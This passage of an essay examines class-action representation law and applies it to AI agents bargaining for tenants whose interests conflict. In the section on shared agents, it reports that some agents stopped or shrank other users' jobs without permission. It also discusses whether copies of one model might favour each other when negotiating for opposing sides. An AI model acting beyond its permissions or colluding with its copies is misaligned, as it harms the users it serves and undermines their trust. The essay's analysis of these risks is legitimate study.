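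The Supreme Court refused to let the class go forward. As Burch explains, people who were already ill wanted the largest possible payments immediately, while healthy people who had been exposed wanted money set aside in case they needed it, so the same representatives could not bargain for both. The right to opt out didn't solve the problem, because some people did not know they had been exposed, and others had no way to judge what a future cancer claim would be worth.

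The Court objected to the lack of a negotiator specifically for the healthy group, not to the amounts. The settlement might even have been generous, but without such a negotiator there was no good reason to trust how it divided the money. Under *Amchem*, adequate representation depends partly on how the parties set up the negotiation, which a judge can check before knowing whether the amounts are fair.

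In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), absent class members were in a harder position because they had no right to leave the class. An asbestos company and its insurers had agreed to a fund of about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it the insurers' money. The lawyers argued that the fund was too small to pay everyone in full, so the class had to be mandatory to stop the first people to sue from emptying it. But the parties had set the size of the fund by agreement and had not shown that no more money was available. The company would have kept almost all its net worth.

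The class in *Ortiz* was divided between the sick and the healthy, and also by date of exposure. People exposed before 1959 had more valuable claims because an old insurance policy covered only those earlier exposures. The Court required the class to be split into subclasses, each with its own representative, because their interests differed. Some of the lawyers also had a conflict. They had separately settled cases for thousands of existing clients, and full payment in those cases depended partly on the success of the class deal.

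### The second aircraft enthusiast

By the 2000s, several lower courts had begun to bind people who had never been in a class. They called this virtual representation, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008). Greg Herrick owned an F-45, a rare aeroplane from the 1930s, and wanted the US aviation agency's technical documents so he could restore it. The agency refused because the documents contained trade secrets. Herrick sued and lost, and the appeals court pointed out two arguments he had failed to make. Less than a month later, his friend Brent Taylor requested the same documents. Taylor then sued too, using Herrick's lawyer and adding the two arguments.

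Taylor and Herrick had very similar interests in the case. Taylor was president of the Antique Aircraft Association, Herrick was a member, and Herrick had asked Taylor to help with the restoration. The appeals court in Washington decided that Herrick had been Taylor's virtual representative, so Herrick's earlier loss bound Taylor too.

The Supreme Court disagreed. Herrick had not understood himself to be suing for Taylor, the first court had done nothing to protect Taylor, and there was no evidence that Taylor had known about the case. Matching interests and a friendship did not make up for this. If they did, judges could create class actions at will, without the protections that real class members receive. The justices also worried that a loose balancing test would cause expensive arguments over who was close to whom, when the purpose of preclusion is to prevent a second lawsuit.

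*Taylor* lists six situations in which a judgment can bind someone who was not a party:

- The person agreed to be bound, for example by treating a neighbour's lawsuit as a test case.
- The person has a particular legal relationship with a party, such as buying the party's land.
- A party with the same interests adequately represented the person, as in a proper class action or a suit by a trustee.
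- The person controlled the first lawsuit from behind the scenes.
- The person is suing as a stand-in for someone who already lost.
- A statute sets up a special procedure that settles everyone's claims, as in bankruptcy.

The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether Taylor was a stand-in for Herrick. It warned that a "mere whiff" of tactics wouldn't be enough, and that the agency would have to show that Herrick controlled Taylor's lawsuit.

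If a top-floor family in the tenants' building sued only for itself and lost, the ruling would not bind its neighbours. The family next door could still sue over the same boiler, with the same lawyer, and make a better argument. It might well lose too, since judges tend to follow earlier rulings on the same legal question.

### The conditions for binding an absent person

These cases and the federal rules for class actions can be combined into one test. A representative's result may bind an absent person if:

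1. The representative and the absent person want the same thing on the matter in dispute, and people whose interests seriously conflict have separate representatives.
2. The representative understood that they were acting for absent people, or the court took care to protect those people.
3. The absent person received notice by a method that someone who really wanted to inform them would have used.
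4. The absent person had a chance to appear and object, alone or through a lawyer.
5. The absent person had a chance to leave the group and keep their own claim.
6. The representation stayed adequate until the end, and a judge independent of both sides approved any settlement.

*Taylor* requires at least conditions 1 and 2 whenever a court relies on adequate representation, but requires notice (condition 3) only sometimes. *Shutts* required conditions 3 to 5, along with adequate representation throughout, for claims mainly about money. Rule 23(e) requires judicial approval of settlements. Trustees and guardians can bind the people they act for without meeting every condition, because the law already holds them to a strict duty of loyalty.

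Condition 5 does not apply when a remedy has to be the same for everyone. If tenants sue for a new boiler, the landlord either replaces it or doesn't, and the result affects every household in the building. Federal rules therefore allow some classes that nobody can leave, usually when the class wants a court order changing what the defendant does. Members might not even receive notice.

Burch describes a 1989 case in which the American Civil Liberties Union challenged an 11 p.m. curfew for minors in Washington, DC. Many of the young people in the class, and their parents, supported the curfew because they thought it kept them safe. The judge certified the class anyway, reasoning that anyone who liked the curfew could still be home by 11. This missed their point, because staying home does nothing about the people who are out. Burch would accept more disagreement within a group when the harm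 and the remedy are collective, but would still notify members and let them comment on the remedy.

*Taylor v. Sturgell, Procedural Due Process, and the Day-in-Court Ideal* (Redish and Katt, 2009) extends the argument beyond class actions. Redish and Katt think *Taylor* was right in general but went too far by rejecting virtual representation even when separate lawsuits could leave a defendant under incompatible orders. For example, a town can't issue a bond for one taxpayer and refuse to issue it for another. In the worst of these cases, they would bind the second taxpayer to the first one's result if the first had adequately represented the second. This seems a sensible exception, but it wouldn't cover the heating refunds, because a landlord can pay one household and not another.

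### Why binding absent people could be fair

It isn't obvious why any of this entitles a court to take away someone's claim. In *The Puzzling Idea of Adjudicative Representation*, Bone (2011) separates two kinds of justification and argues that neither fits the law.

According to outcome theories, courts exist to reach results that match people's legal rights. Suppose one tenant has fought hard over the boiler, had no reason to harm her neighbour, and lost. A second trial would cost money and would probably be no more accurate than the first. The neighbour might win it, but that alone doesn't justify holding it, because the second result could just as easily be the wrong one. On this view, a court may bind the neighbour to the first result even if the first tenant didn't represent her and had never heard of her.

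This would justify far more than American law allows. *Taylor* would have been wrongly decided, at least on the questions Herrick had already argued, and so would *Mullane*, because letters to the beneficiaries would hardly have changed the result. The court had already appointed lawyers to protect them, most had too little at stake to take part, and the bank held the evidence.

Process theories begin with people's right to take part in decisions about their own claims. Redish and Katt, for example, compare the right to run one's own lawsuit to the right to take part in politics in one's own way. A person keeps this right even if someone else would make better choices. On this view, a representative can bind an absent person only if she is so close to that person that her choices can count as the person's own. A trustee who acts only for the beneficiaries may qualify. But a tenant who leads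 a class action has a claim of her own, and at best owes loyalty to the class as a whole, while each of her neighbours has a separate right. If process theories are correct, it is hard to see how an ordinary class action can bind anyone who didn't agree to it.

Many judges and scholars respond that class members can leave, can speak, and have someone loyal to speak for them, so each protection may make up for weaknesses in the others. Bone rejects this as a justification for treating class actions as a special case. He would instead treat the right to a day in court as more flexible, which would allow courts to bind absent people in some situations outside class actions too.

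Bone is right that no single principle produces the list of conditions. People can object to a judgment because it was probably wrong or because they had no say in it, and it would be surprising if one principle covered both objections. Aligned interests, a representative who knows her role and an independent judge make a bad result less likely. A hearing, notice and a chance to opt out give people some say. The combination becomes suspect when a court uses one protection to excuse the lack of another, for instance when it accepts a representative with a serious conflict because people could have opted out on a form that few of them read.

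Jay Tidmarsh offered a simpler standard in *Rethinking Adequacy of Representation* (2009). As Bone quotes it, representation is adequate if it can reasonably be expected to leave each class member "in no worse a position" than if she had kept control of her own case. Lawyers sometimes call this the "do no harm" standard. An advantage is that it ignores harmless conflicts. Forty tenants will never agree about everything, and a harmless disagreement is a poor reason to stop a lawsuit that would help them all.

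The difficulty is that the standard compares a settlement with what each person would have recovered by suing alone. A tenant with a £300 refund to claim would probably recover nothing alone, because a lawyer would cost more than the refund. Almost any settlement would leave her no worse off, even one that paid her £5 and her lawyer a very large fee. A family whose child ended up in hospital might have a claim worth £20,000, and a settlement would have to come much closer to that amount. The standard therefore protects people who could have sued alone far better than it protects the people for whom class actions are most useful. Tidmarsh could answer that Rule 23(e) still requires the judge to refuse an unfair settlement, even if the representation was adequate, but that relies heavily on the judge.

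### Reopening a judgment later

An absent person may discover only after the case is over that their representative was inadequate. Daniel Stephenson served in Vietnam, where the US military sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange. In 1984 its manufacturers settled a class action by veterans for $180 million. The settlement paid for deaths and disabilities that occurred before the end of 1994. Stephenson learned that he had cancer in 1998, when no money was left, but the settlement still barred his claim.

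He sued anyway, bringing what lawyers call a collateral attack, a challenge to a judgment in a separate, later case. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because nobody had adequately represented veterans who fell ill after 1994. The Supreme Court divided four to four on the question in 2003, which left the appeals court's decision in place but set no precedent for other courts. The manufacturers eventually defeated the later Agent Orange suits because they had made the product to the government's specifications.

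*How Like a Winter* (Koniak, 2004) argues that absent members must be free to bring such a challenge. Class members receive notices telling them that they needn't come to court because the representatives will look after them, so it would be strange to tell them afterwards that they lost their rights by not coming. They also can't judge a lawyer's work before the lawyer has finished it.

Woolley, in *The Jurisdictional Nature of Adequate Representation in Class Litigation*, argues that a person with no connection to the state where a class action is heard can stay at home and still dispute later whether they were adequately represented. A Kansas court ordinarily has no power over a person with no connection to Kansas. After *Shutts* it can bind such a person, but only if the representation is adequate, and it can't order them to travel to Kansas to argue about whether it was. Woolley accepts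 that the answer changes for someone who does have a connection to the state and has received a formal notice requiring them to appear.

The argument for finality is that it gets the whole class a larger settlement. A defendant pays a large sum partly to be finished with the dispute, and will offer less if any class member can reopen the case ten years later. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, favoured finality in its *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation* (2010). Under the *Principles*, a class member can't later contest the adequacy of their representation if the first court made the necessary findings, but can still bring a challenge if those findings weren't made or reasonable notice wasn't given.

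Marcel Kahan and Linda Silberman proposed a similar compromise in 1998. A later court would examine the procedure the first court used to check whether the class was adequately represented, but would not decide that question again. Kahan and Silberman thought this would encourage courts to use good procedures and class members to object while the first judge could still act on their objections.

In *Epstein v. MCA*, a federal appeals panel allowed a later attack in 1997, then withdrew that opinion and forbade the attack in 1999. Koniak thinks the fears about finality are overblown, and notes that courts rarely had to decide the question even when most lawyers assumed later attacks were possible. This is some evidence for Koniak's view, although a rarely used right can still affect what a defendant is willing to pay.

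The compromise is reasonable for someone who received a clear description of the settlement, understood that it affected her and ignored it, but not for Stephenson, who was healthy in 1984 and had no idea that he would need to object. The Agent Orange settlement also had the flaw that the Court later condemned in *Amchem*, since it joined people who were already ill with people who weren't. If a court never gave the second group a separate representative, its finding that the group was adequately represented deserves little weight.

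### When both sides want the deal

A judge asked to approve a class settlement usually hears from a class lawyer and a defendant who both want it approved. Rutherglen (1996) calls the class lawyer's conflict of interest built-in. The lawyer can earn a generous fee, and win good terms for a few named plaintiffs, by giving up the claims of absent members. The defendant cares about the total cost and will usually let more of it go to the lawyer if the total falls. Until they reach a deal, the two sides watch each other for mistakes and exaggerations, but afterwards neither has much reason to point out the deal's flaws.

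People represented in a lawsuit can end up worse off than if their representatives had lost. BancBoston, a mortgage lender, had been holding too much of its customers' money in the accounts from which it paid their taxes and insurance. In 1994 an Alabama court approved a class settlement that gave the customers interest on the excess. Dexter Kamilewicz, a homeowner in Maine, got $2.19. But the settlement also let the lender take the class lawyers' fee from its customers' accounts, and it took $91.33 from his. A federal court refused to hear his challenge, but in 2003 Vermont's highest court held that the settlement did not bind homeowners there.

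Jack Weinstein, the judge who had approved the Agent Orange settlement, wrote about the problem with Karin Schwartz in 1995. "Notes from the Cave" alludes to the prisoners in Plato's *Republic* who see only the shadows of things on a wall. The judge is in a similar position, knowing the case mostly through what the lawyers choose to show, and the lawyers all show the same thing once they have settled.

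Koniak has suggested barring lawyers from representing two classes against the same defendant at once, because a lawyer could settle one group's claims cheaply to get a better price for the other. Lawyers who ask a judge to approve a settlement would also have to disclose all the important facts against it. If the lawyers or the court failed in duties of this kind, the settlement would be void. The disclosure rule seems especially useful because it would make someone who knows the deal's weaknesses describe them to the judge. But it would be hard to enforce, because the two sides best placed to notice an omission would both want the settlement approved.

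Courts can also appoint someone whose only job is to look for problems. *Mullane* reached the Supreme Court because Kenneth Mullane, a lawyer whom the New York court had appointed to represent the beneficiaries entitled to the fund's income, objected that nobody had told them about the case. The appointee's fees may come out of the absent people's share, and the justices noted that someone could run up fees in the beneficiaries' names on a contest that got them nothing. But for a settlement that ends thousands of claims, the cost per person would normally be tiny.

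A few class members object to settlements themselves. Some lawyers used to file objections only so that the class lawyers would pay them to withdraw. Since 2018, Rule 23 has required a judge to approve any such payment. The same amendments direct judges to consider whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, how much the lawyers will get and when, and whether the deal treats class members fairly compared with one another. Judges may also refuse approval unless members get a second chance to opt out once they can see the terms. This is far more useful than an early opt-out, since a tenant can hardly decide whether to accept a heating settlement before she knows the amount. None of these rules requires anyone to argue against the deal, so a busy judge still has to look for problems in a settlement that both sides support.

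### Asking people to join

In England and Wales, people who want to join an ordinary group lawsuit must usually sign up. An old procedure also lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with "the same interest", but judges apply it strictly. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped a privacy claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because each user's damages would have needed individual proof.

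Under an opt-in system, the 39 neighbours of the tenant who sued over the heating would keep their claims unless they chose to join her, but they might never recover anything. When the consumer group Which? sued over price-fixed football shirts in 2007, the law required buyers to sign up, and only about 130 of the many people who had bought the shirts did so at first.

Parliament responded in 2015 by allowing opt-out cases for breaches of competition law. A specialist tribunal decides whether the proposed representative is suitable and whether members should have to opt in or opt out, and it must approve any settlement of an opt-out case. People who live outside the UK still have to opt in. In 2025 the tribunal approved a £200 million settlement with Mastercard on behalf of tens of millions of shoppers, though the claim had once been for about £14 billion. The main opponent of the settlement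 was the investment firm that had paid for the lawsuit. The firm had its own return to protect, but it was well informed and had the money to argue that the settlement was too low. American judges often have to review settlements without such an opponent.

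## One agent for people whose interests differ

A judge can reject a class settlement when one lawyer has bargained for people who want different things. Tenants who share an AI agent have no judge to do this. A shared agent is probably the cheapest option for a platform to offer, and it also has advantages for tenants. A landlord can't easily ignore two hundred households that answer together, and an agent that knows what all of them want can look for a deal that suits them all. But sometimes the best deal for most of them leaves the others worse off.

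### Two packages

Suppose we change the invented case so that a single AI agent bargains for all 200 households. Of these, 160 are long-term tenants, and 40 rent by the month because they expect to move soon. The landlord's pricing agent offers a choice of two packages. Package A cuts the rent on long leases and recovers some of the money through a surcharge on monthly ones. Package B gives everyone a smaller cut. The table shows each household's gain or loss over a year, compared with what it could get by bargaining alone.

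| | Each of 160 long-term households | Each of 40 monthly households | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | +$600 | −$900 | +$60,000 |
| Package B | +$300 | +$150 | +$54,000 |
| Package A plus a payment between tenants | +$337.50 | +$150 | +$60,000 |

An agent that aims to save the tenants as much as possible in total will choose A over B. A would also win a vote, 160 to 40. A do-no-harm rule like Tidmarsh's leaves only B, because 40 households would do better on their own than under A.

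One argument for A is that a household choosing before it knew which kind of tenant it would be, with a four-in-five chance of being long-term, would gain $300 on average from A and $270 from B. If the building faced many choices like this, and different households lost each time, everyone could end up richer by always taking the larger total. But the monthly tenants already know which group they are in, and most will have moved out before a later deal could make up for their $900 loss.

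A developer could also tell the agent to give some tenants' interests more weight than others'. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared agent's job as maximising a weighted sum of its users' interests, within limits such as keeping their secrets, but someone else has to supply the weights. Moving from A to B costs the long-term households $48,000 and gains the monthly ones $42,000. The agent therefore switches to B if it values a dollar for a monthly household at more than about $1.14 for a long-term one. Tenants might never see the weights, which determine whether 40 households lose $900 each.

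Without such instructions, many models seem to favour total output over equal shares. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks, which stood in for paid work, to twelve smaller models of unequal ability. Giving most of the work to the ablest got more done for the money, but sharing it out was more equal. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while handing out tasks at random scored 0.82. Threats and temptations in the prompt could push the models towards more equal shares, which suggests the preference was shallow. The recipients were software and the models are now old, so this is weak evidence about how a current agent would treat monthly tenants, but it is still a reason to want to read the agent's instructions.

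If the 40 monthly households had their own agent, it would refuse A as it stands. But A is worth $6,000 more than B in total, so the two agents could agree to divide the gain. If each long-term household pays $262.50, the total is $42,000, or $1,050 for each monthly household. Each monthly household then ends up with $150, exactly as under B, and each long-term household has $337.50 instead of $300. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. A slightly larger payment would leave both groups better off than under B. At $281.25, for example, each long-term household ends up with $318.75 and each monthly household with $225.

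A shared agent could propose the same payment, but the payment doesn't change the total, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason to arrange it. The long-term majority also has a good reason to vote against it. An agent that works only for the monthly households has a reason to insist on it, which is a practical argument for the separate negotiators the Supreme Court wanted in *Amchem*.

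How much such an agent can get depends on what happens if it refuses. If a refusal leads to package B, it can hold out for $262.50. If a refusal leaves every household to bargain alone, the long-term tenants need to pay only $225 each to cancel the monthly tenants' loss, and the monthly tenants may gain nothing.

Two AI negotiators might also miss a deal. In a simulated car sale in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the buyer's agent offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller's agent then planned to add accessories and push that figure back down to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but together they brought the agents no closer to a deal. Prompting the agents to plan their trades produced no clear gain in efficiency.

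An agent may also be less generous than the person it represents. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put models in the place of people who had judged their own share of a pirates' treasure. The models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, though some people did. A long-term tenant might happily take $300 instead of $600 to keep the student next door from losing $900, but her agent probably won't find that out unless it asks her.

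Under the test for binding absent people, the shared agent stops being an adequate representative when it starts to favour package A, because its users no longer want the same thing and nobody speaks separately for the 40. Notice and a right to leave would help somewhat, since a monthly household that left in time would avoid the $900 loss, but it would still miss the $150 it could have had under B.

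### Rules for lawyers with several clients

Lawyers often represent several people at once, such as business partners or passengers injured in the same crash. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own codes, allow this within limits. Under *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict if representing one client will be directly adverse to another. A lawyer also has a conflict if there is a "significant risk" that duties to someone else, or the lawyer's own interests, will materially limit the work done for a client.

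The lawyer may continue despite the conflict only if all of these are true:

- The lawyer reasonably believes that they can represent each affected client competently and diligently.
- The law does not prohibit it.
- No client is making a claim against another in the same proceeding.
- Each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

One lawyer could probably represent all 200 households in March, when they all want lower rents and gain by acting together. Once the landlord offers package A, it is hard to see how that lawyer could argue for it on behalf of 160 clients and against it on behalf of the other 40. The 40 could sign a consent form, but that would not meet the first requirement.

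*Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023), by the law firm HWG, discusses a criminal investigation in Georgia in which several of the people under scrutiny had agreed to keep sharing one lawyer. The firm argues that consent cannot cure some conflicts, and that it is hard to imagine a lawyer diligently representing two clients when one accuses the other of a crime. The tenants' conflict is much less serious, but a monthly tenant who sued a neighbour over the surcharge would create one close to that.

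Rule 1.8(g) covers aggregate settlements, in which a lawyer settles several clients' claims together. According to the text in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *ABA Opinion 06-438*, each client must give informed consent in a signed document after the lawyer has disclosed the details. The New York City Bar's *Formal Opinion 2009-6* (2009) lists the recommended disclosures, which include the total amount, all the claims the settlement covers and the terms on which each client takes part. The rule aims to stop lawyers from trading one client's interests for another's. Under it, a monthly tenant would learn that her loss of $900 was helping to pay for her neighbours' $600, and she could refuse. She would not learn this from a platform that showed each household only its own figure.

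The New York City Bar concluded that clients can't give up their right to approve a settlement by agreeing at the start to accept whatever the majority decides, and most jurisdictions that have considered the question agree, according to Hinshaw's *City of New York Bar Issues Formal Opinion*. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Disaggregating the Aggregate Settlement Rule* cites a 1999 Colorado case in which a group settlement was invalid because a few plaintiffs had decided for everyone. A line in the tenants' terms of service such as "you accept any deal the agent makes for the group" would be the kind of advance waiver that lawyers may not use.

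The American Law Institute disagreed. The same *Principles* that favoured the finality of class judgments would let clients agree in advance, with informed consent, to follow a substantial majority. Otherwise one stubborn client can ruin a settlement for hundreds of others, or threaten to do so to get paid more. The proposal requires a separate vote for each category of client when the terms differ significantly between them, so the monthly tenants could still reject package A even if 160 of the 200 clients voted for it. That seems a better rule than a simple majority or unanimity.

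Rule 1.8(g) does not govern certified class actions, as the ABA Journal's *We're in This Together* notes. In those cases, a judge's approval replaces signatures from thousands of people. The tenants' shared agent has neither their signatures nor a judge's approval. The Model Rules do not apply directly to software, but the consent rule may suit an AI agent better than it suits a law firm. A lawyer might need weeks to explain a settlement to 200 clients and answer their questions, but an agent could talk to them all in one evening.

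When clients' interests come into conflict partway through a case, the lawyer may have to withdraw. Under the comments to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7*, a withdrawing lawyer must limit the harm to the clients, get the court's approval where necessary and keep protecting the confidences of any client the lawyer no longer represents. Under *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.7*, a lawyer's ability to drop some clients and keep others depends partly on whether the lawyer can meet the duties owed to the former clients while representing the remaining ones adequately.

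The tenants' agent would have trouble meeting that standard. By the time package A arrives, some monthly tenants may have told it how large a surcharge they would pay before moving out. If the agent drops them and continues to represent the long-term tenants, it can use that figure against them. A lawyer can't forget a secret on purpose, but a provider can replace the agent with a fresh copy that never saw the conversations. The provider would have to do this for both groups and block access to the old records. The monthly tenants would also need time to find another representative, so an agent that withdraws at two in the morning, when the offer expires at six, would do little to limit the harm to them.

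### What a shared agent does better

The argument for separate agents assumes that they can work together, but recent evidence suggests they often can't. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The shared agent got better results for the group in all four simulated settings, which included 77 scenarios in total.

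In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run.

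The score in that setting was the total value of the finished jobs, so a shared agent could do well by sacrificing somebody's work, much as the tenants' agent does when it chooses package A. This criticism doesn't apply to the setting in which groups ordered food or booked trips, where Paliskara and colleagues measured whether the final order respected one person's request, for example to eat early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent respected the request about twice as often as teams of personal agents did. In the teams, the person's own agent had nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order often placed it before the message arrived. A tenant with an unusual need may be better off sharing an agent that has received the request than having their own agent whose messages arrive too late.

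Some of these failures were easy to reduce. When an agent couldn't place the order until it had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. In a simulated clinic, an urgent patient needed an appointment on a full day, which meant moving someone else's. Separate Opus 5 agents with clear instructions found appointments for both patients in 95% of cases, while the shared agent did so in 84%. So separate agents can do better than a shared one if someone gives them a good procedure, though nobody may be able to do that when the agents belong to different companies.

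The requests in *Worse Together* competed for a limited resource, but a sensible compromise was mostly possible. Shared agents do worse when users openly disagree. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on instructions from several people at once, and nearly all became less accurate when the instructions conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. The drop was smaller for newer models such as GPT-5.6-Sol (94% to 87%) and GLM-5.3 (94% to 91%).

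They also had models guard confidential information, such as a salary database, from people who weren't entitled to see it and sometimes lied about who they were. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. A shared agent will struggle to find a deal if it refuses to discuss anybody's position, but if it leaks, it will eventually tell the long-term tenants how much the monthly ones would pay.

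Together, these results favour a shared agent for finding a good deal and separate representatives for deciding whether to accept it, and a single negotiation could use both.

### A go-between that either side can refuse

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested something like this with 344 people. They negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain, which a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. For some of the pairs that reached a deal, an AI system then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, promised to keep what they said confidential, and drafted a new agreement. The new agreement replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

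Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. Only one accepted in nine pairs, and neither did in the remaining pair. The AI system almost never changed the price and mostly added terms the pairs hadn't thought to include, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. People in the groups that used it rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who kept their original deal.

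The mutual veto makes it safer to tell the truth. A buyer who needs the domain for a launch next week will hide the deadline during the price negotiation, because the seller could charge more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can reveal the deadline without risking that price, since she can reject any new deal that is worse for her. The seller may then admit that he wants the money quickly too. If the AI system could impose its proposals, both of them would have to keep bargaining during the interview. In ten of the 75 pairs, the system would also have forced a deal on someone who refused it.

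Earlier software offered people similar second chances with much less success. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of a bicycle-parts negotiation in which 163 pairs reached deals they could have improved. Only 52 pairs tried, and 21 succeeded. To improve a deal, a pair had to negotiate with each other again, which people tend to dislike, whereas a short private interview takes little effort.

The high acceptance rate doesn't prove the new deals were better. Yang and Nyarko measured what people thought of their agreements, not what the agreements were worth, and some of the extra satisfaction may have come simply from having someone listen. The stakes were also modest. People can only veto harm they notice, so they could still accept a proposal that left out something like the tenth-floor couple's heating claim.

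A neutral go-between also can't replace the tenants' own representative. A lawyer for several clients generally has to share relevant information among them, and according to the comments to Rule 1.7, joint representation will almost certainly be inadequate if one client wants to keep such information from another. A go-between can keep everyone's secrets because it isn't supposed to take sides, but the monthly tenants still need someone on their side to tell them whether $150 is a good offer.

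The veto is also harder to use with 200 households than with two people. If each household had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all 200 would accept only about 13% of the time. It would be more practical to give each group a veto. The monthly tenants would vote separately on package A, and a household that disagreed with its group could leave and bargain alone. This gives some power to whoever defines the groups. A landlord who wanted A, for example, would prefer a single group of "tenants", in which the monthly tenants had no separate veto.

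A veto also protects only people's starting position. In the experiment, that was a deal they had just made for themselves. If the landlord can threaten to stop monthly renting, the monthly tenants' right to refuse protects them much less.

### The same model on both sides

The tenants and the landlord might have different agents that run on copies of the same model. Law firms face a similar problem. Under the Model Rules, one lawyer's conflict usually counts as a conflict for the whole firm, so a firm normally can't represent both the landlord and the tenants, even through different lawyers. But lawyers who went to the same law school can represent opposing sides without objection.

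Two copies of an agent with separate instructions, memories and records are more like two lawyers who were classmates. If the copies share a memory, or if either can read the other's records, they are more like lawyers at the same firm. The provider might also gain from serving both sides, which is a further problem. Copies are also far more alike than any two lawyers, and this could matter even if the provider keeps them perfectly separate.

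Copies of the same model might go easy on each other when they represent opposing sides. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether five models acted as though they cared about the welfare of other AI systems, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of this concern for their own model family than for others. Showing such concern is very different from giving away a client's money, and a model could care about its copy without caring about the landlord who uses it. But a human negotiator who was fond of the other side's negotiator would have to tell the client, and a provider could easily test its model for similar favoritism by having it bargain against copies of itself and against rival models.

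Shared blind spots seem a more likely problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services for their jobs. A group could complete the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, each service's overall share of choices was about the same in both conditions, so the gain came from agents in a group having different inputs.

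Two hundred copies of a model that read the same draft lease could all make the same mistake. If one copy treats the surrender of the heating claims as a routine clause, the others probably will too, and the 200 households will in effect have had only one review of the lease. If the landlord's agent is also a copy, the landlord can rehearse against the tenants' model as many times as it likes and learn which arguments make it concede. The tenants could do the same to the landlord's agent, but few households would think of it.

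None of this justifies banning both sides from using the same model, particularly if the tenants would otherwise have a much weaker agent. But the platform could at least tell the tenants which model the landlord uses, and have a different model or a person check any clause that gives up a legal claim.

### People who cannot choose

A veto doesn't help people who can't use it. A baby, a person with advanced dementia, or a tenant who will move into the building in three years can't reject a settlement. The usual legal solution is to appoint someone to act for them under a court's supervision.

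A guardian ad litem represents a child or an incapacitated adult in a particular case. Guardians and similar representatives generally try to follow what the person would have wanted if there is good evidence of it, and otherwise act in the person's interests. Their consent may not be enough to settle a claim. In California, a parent who settles a child's injury claim needs a judge's approval, because even a loving parent might accept too little to get the money sooner. An AI agent could help a guardian read medical bills or compare offers, but the guardian should remain the one who answers to the court.

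People with future claims are harder to represent, since nobody knows who they are and they cannot object to the representative chosen for them. Since 1994, US bankruptcy law has let companies with asbestos liabilities transfer them to a trust that pays the victims. The court must appoint a representative for people who have not yet made a claim, and there must be reasonable assurance that the trust can pay them in much the same way as people who claim now. In 2022, in the bankruptcy of the talc supplier Imerys, a federal appeals court held that this representative must be independent and owe future claimants undivided loyalty. It still upheld the appointment of a lawyer whose firm also represented some of Imerys's insurers in another case.

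If the tenants' deal fixed a formula for rents over the next ten years, future tenants would need someone similar, because neither group of current tenants would have much reason to protect them. Packages A and B might both look good to everyone in the building because the landlord expected to recover the money from future tenants.

Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, argues that AI agents could represent people international organisations rarely hear from, such as communities affected by war. In a project called "Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla", Albrecht's team at the United Nations University was testing avatars that answer questions as a refugee and a combatant from the border between Sudan and Chad. Another AI agent selects the material they draw on. The avatars could help with quick assessments where surveys are too dangerous, or let officials try out a policy before discussing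 it with the people affected.

Albrecht warns that officials could use an avatar to justify a policy that harms the people it supposedly represents, and adds that taking part is a right as well as a source of information. Albrecht would therefore use AI proxies to supplement human participation, not replace it, and would tell the affected communities about the proxies and let them opt out. The opt-out is hard to apply. A refugee can withdraw her own interview, but it isn't clear how she could withdraw from an avatar that speaks for refugees in general. She didn't appoint it and can't dismiss it, and other refugees may disagree with her about whether it is any good.

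It may be best to let such a proxy raise objections but never give consent. If an avatar of a future tenant objected that the rent formula has no upper limit, the people in the room could check, and would lose only a few minutes if it was wrong. If the avatar could agree to the formula, a mistake might cost real tenants money for ten years, and the landlord could say the tenants had been represented. An invented objection could also do harm by delaying urgent aid, so a proxy's objection should lead to an inquiry, preferably one that includes asking some actual refugees, and not serve as a veto.

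Karin Schwartz, now a judge in California, wrote about judges in Plato's cave with Jack Weinstein and has proposed another limited use. Schwartz (2026), in *Return to the cave*, reports seeing as many as two requests a week to approve class settlements, compared with one or two a year when she was a law clerk in the 1990s. A judge with nearly a thousand cases can't examine each settlement in the depth that Weinstein wanted.

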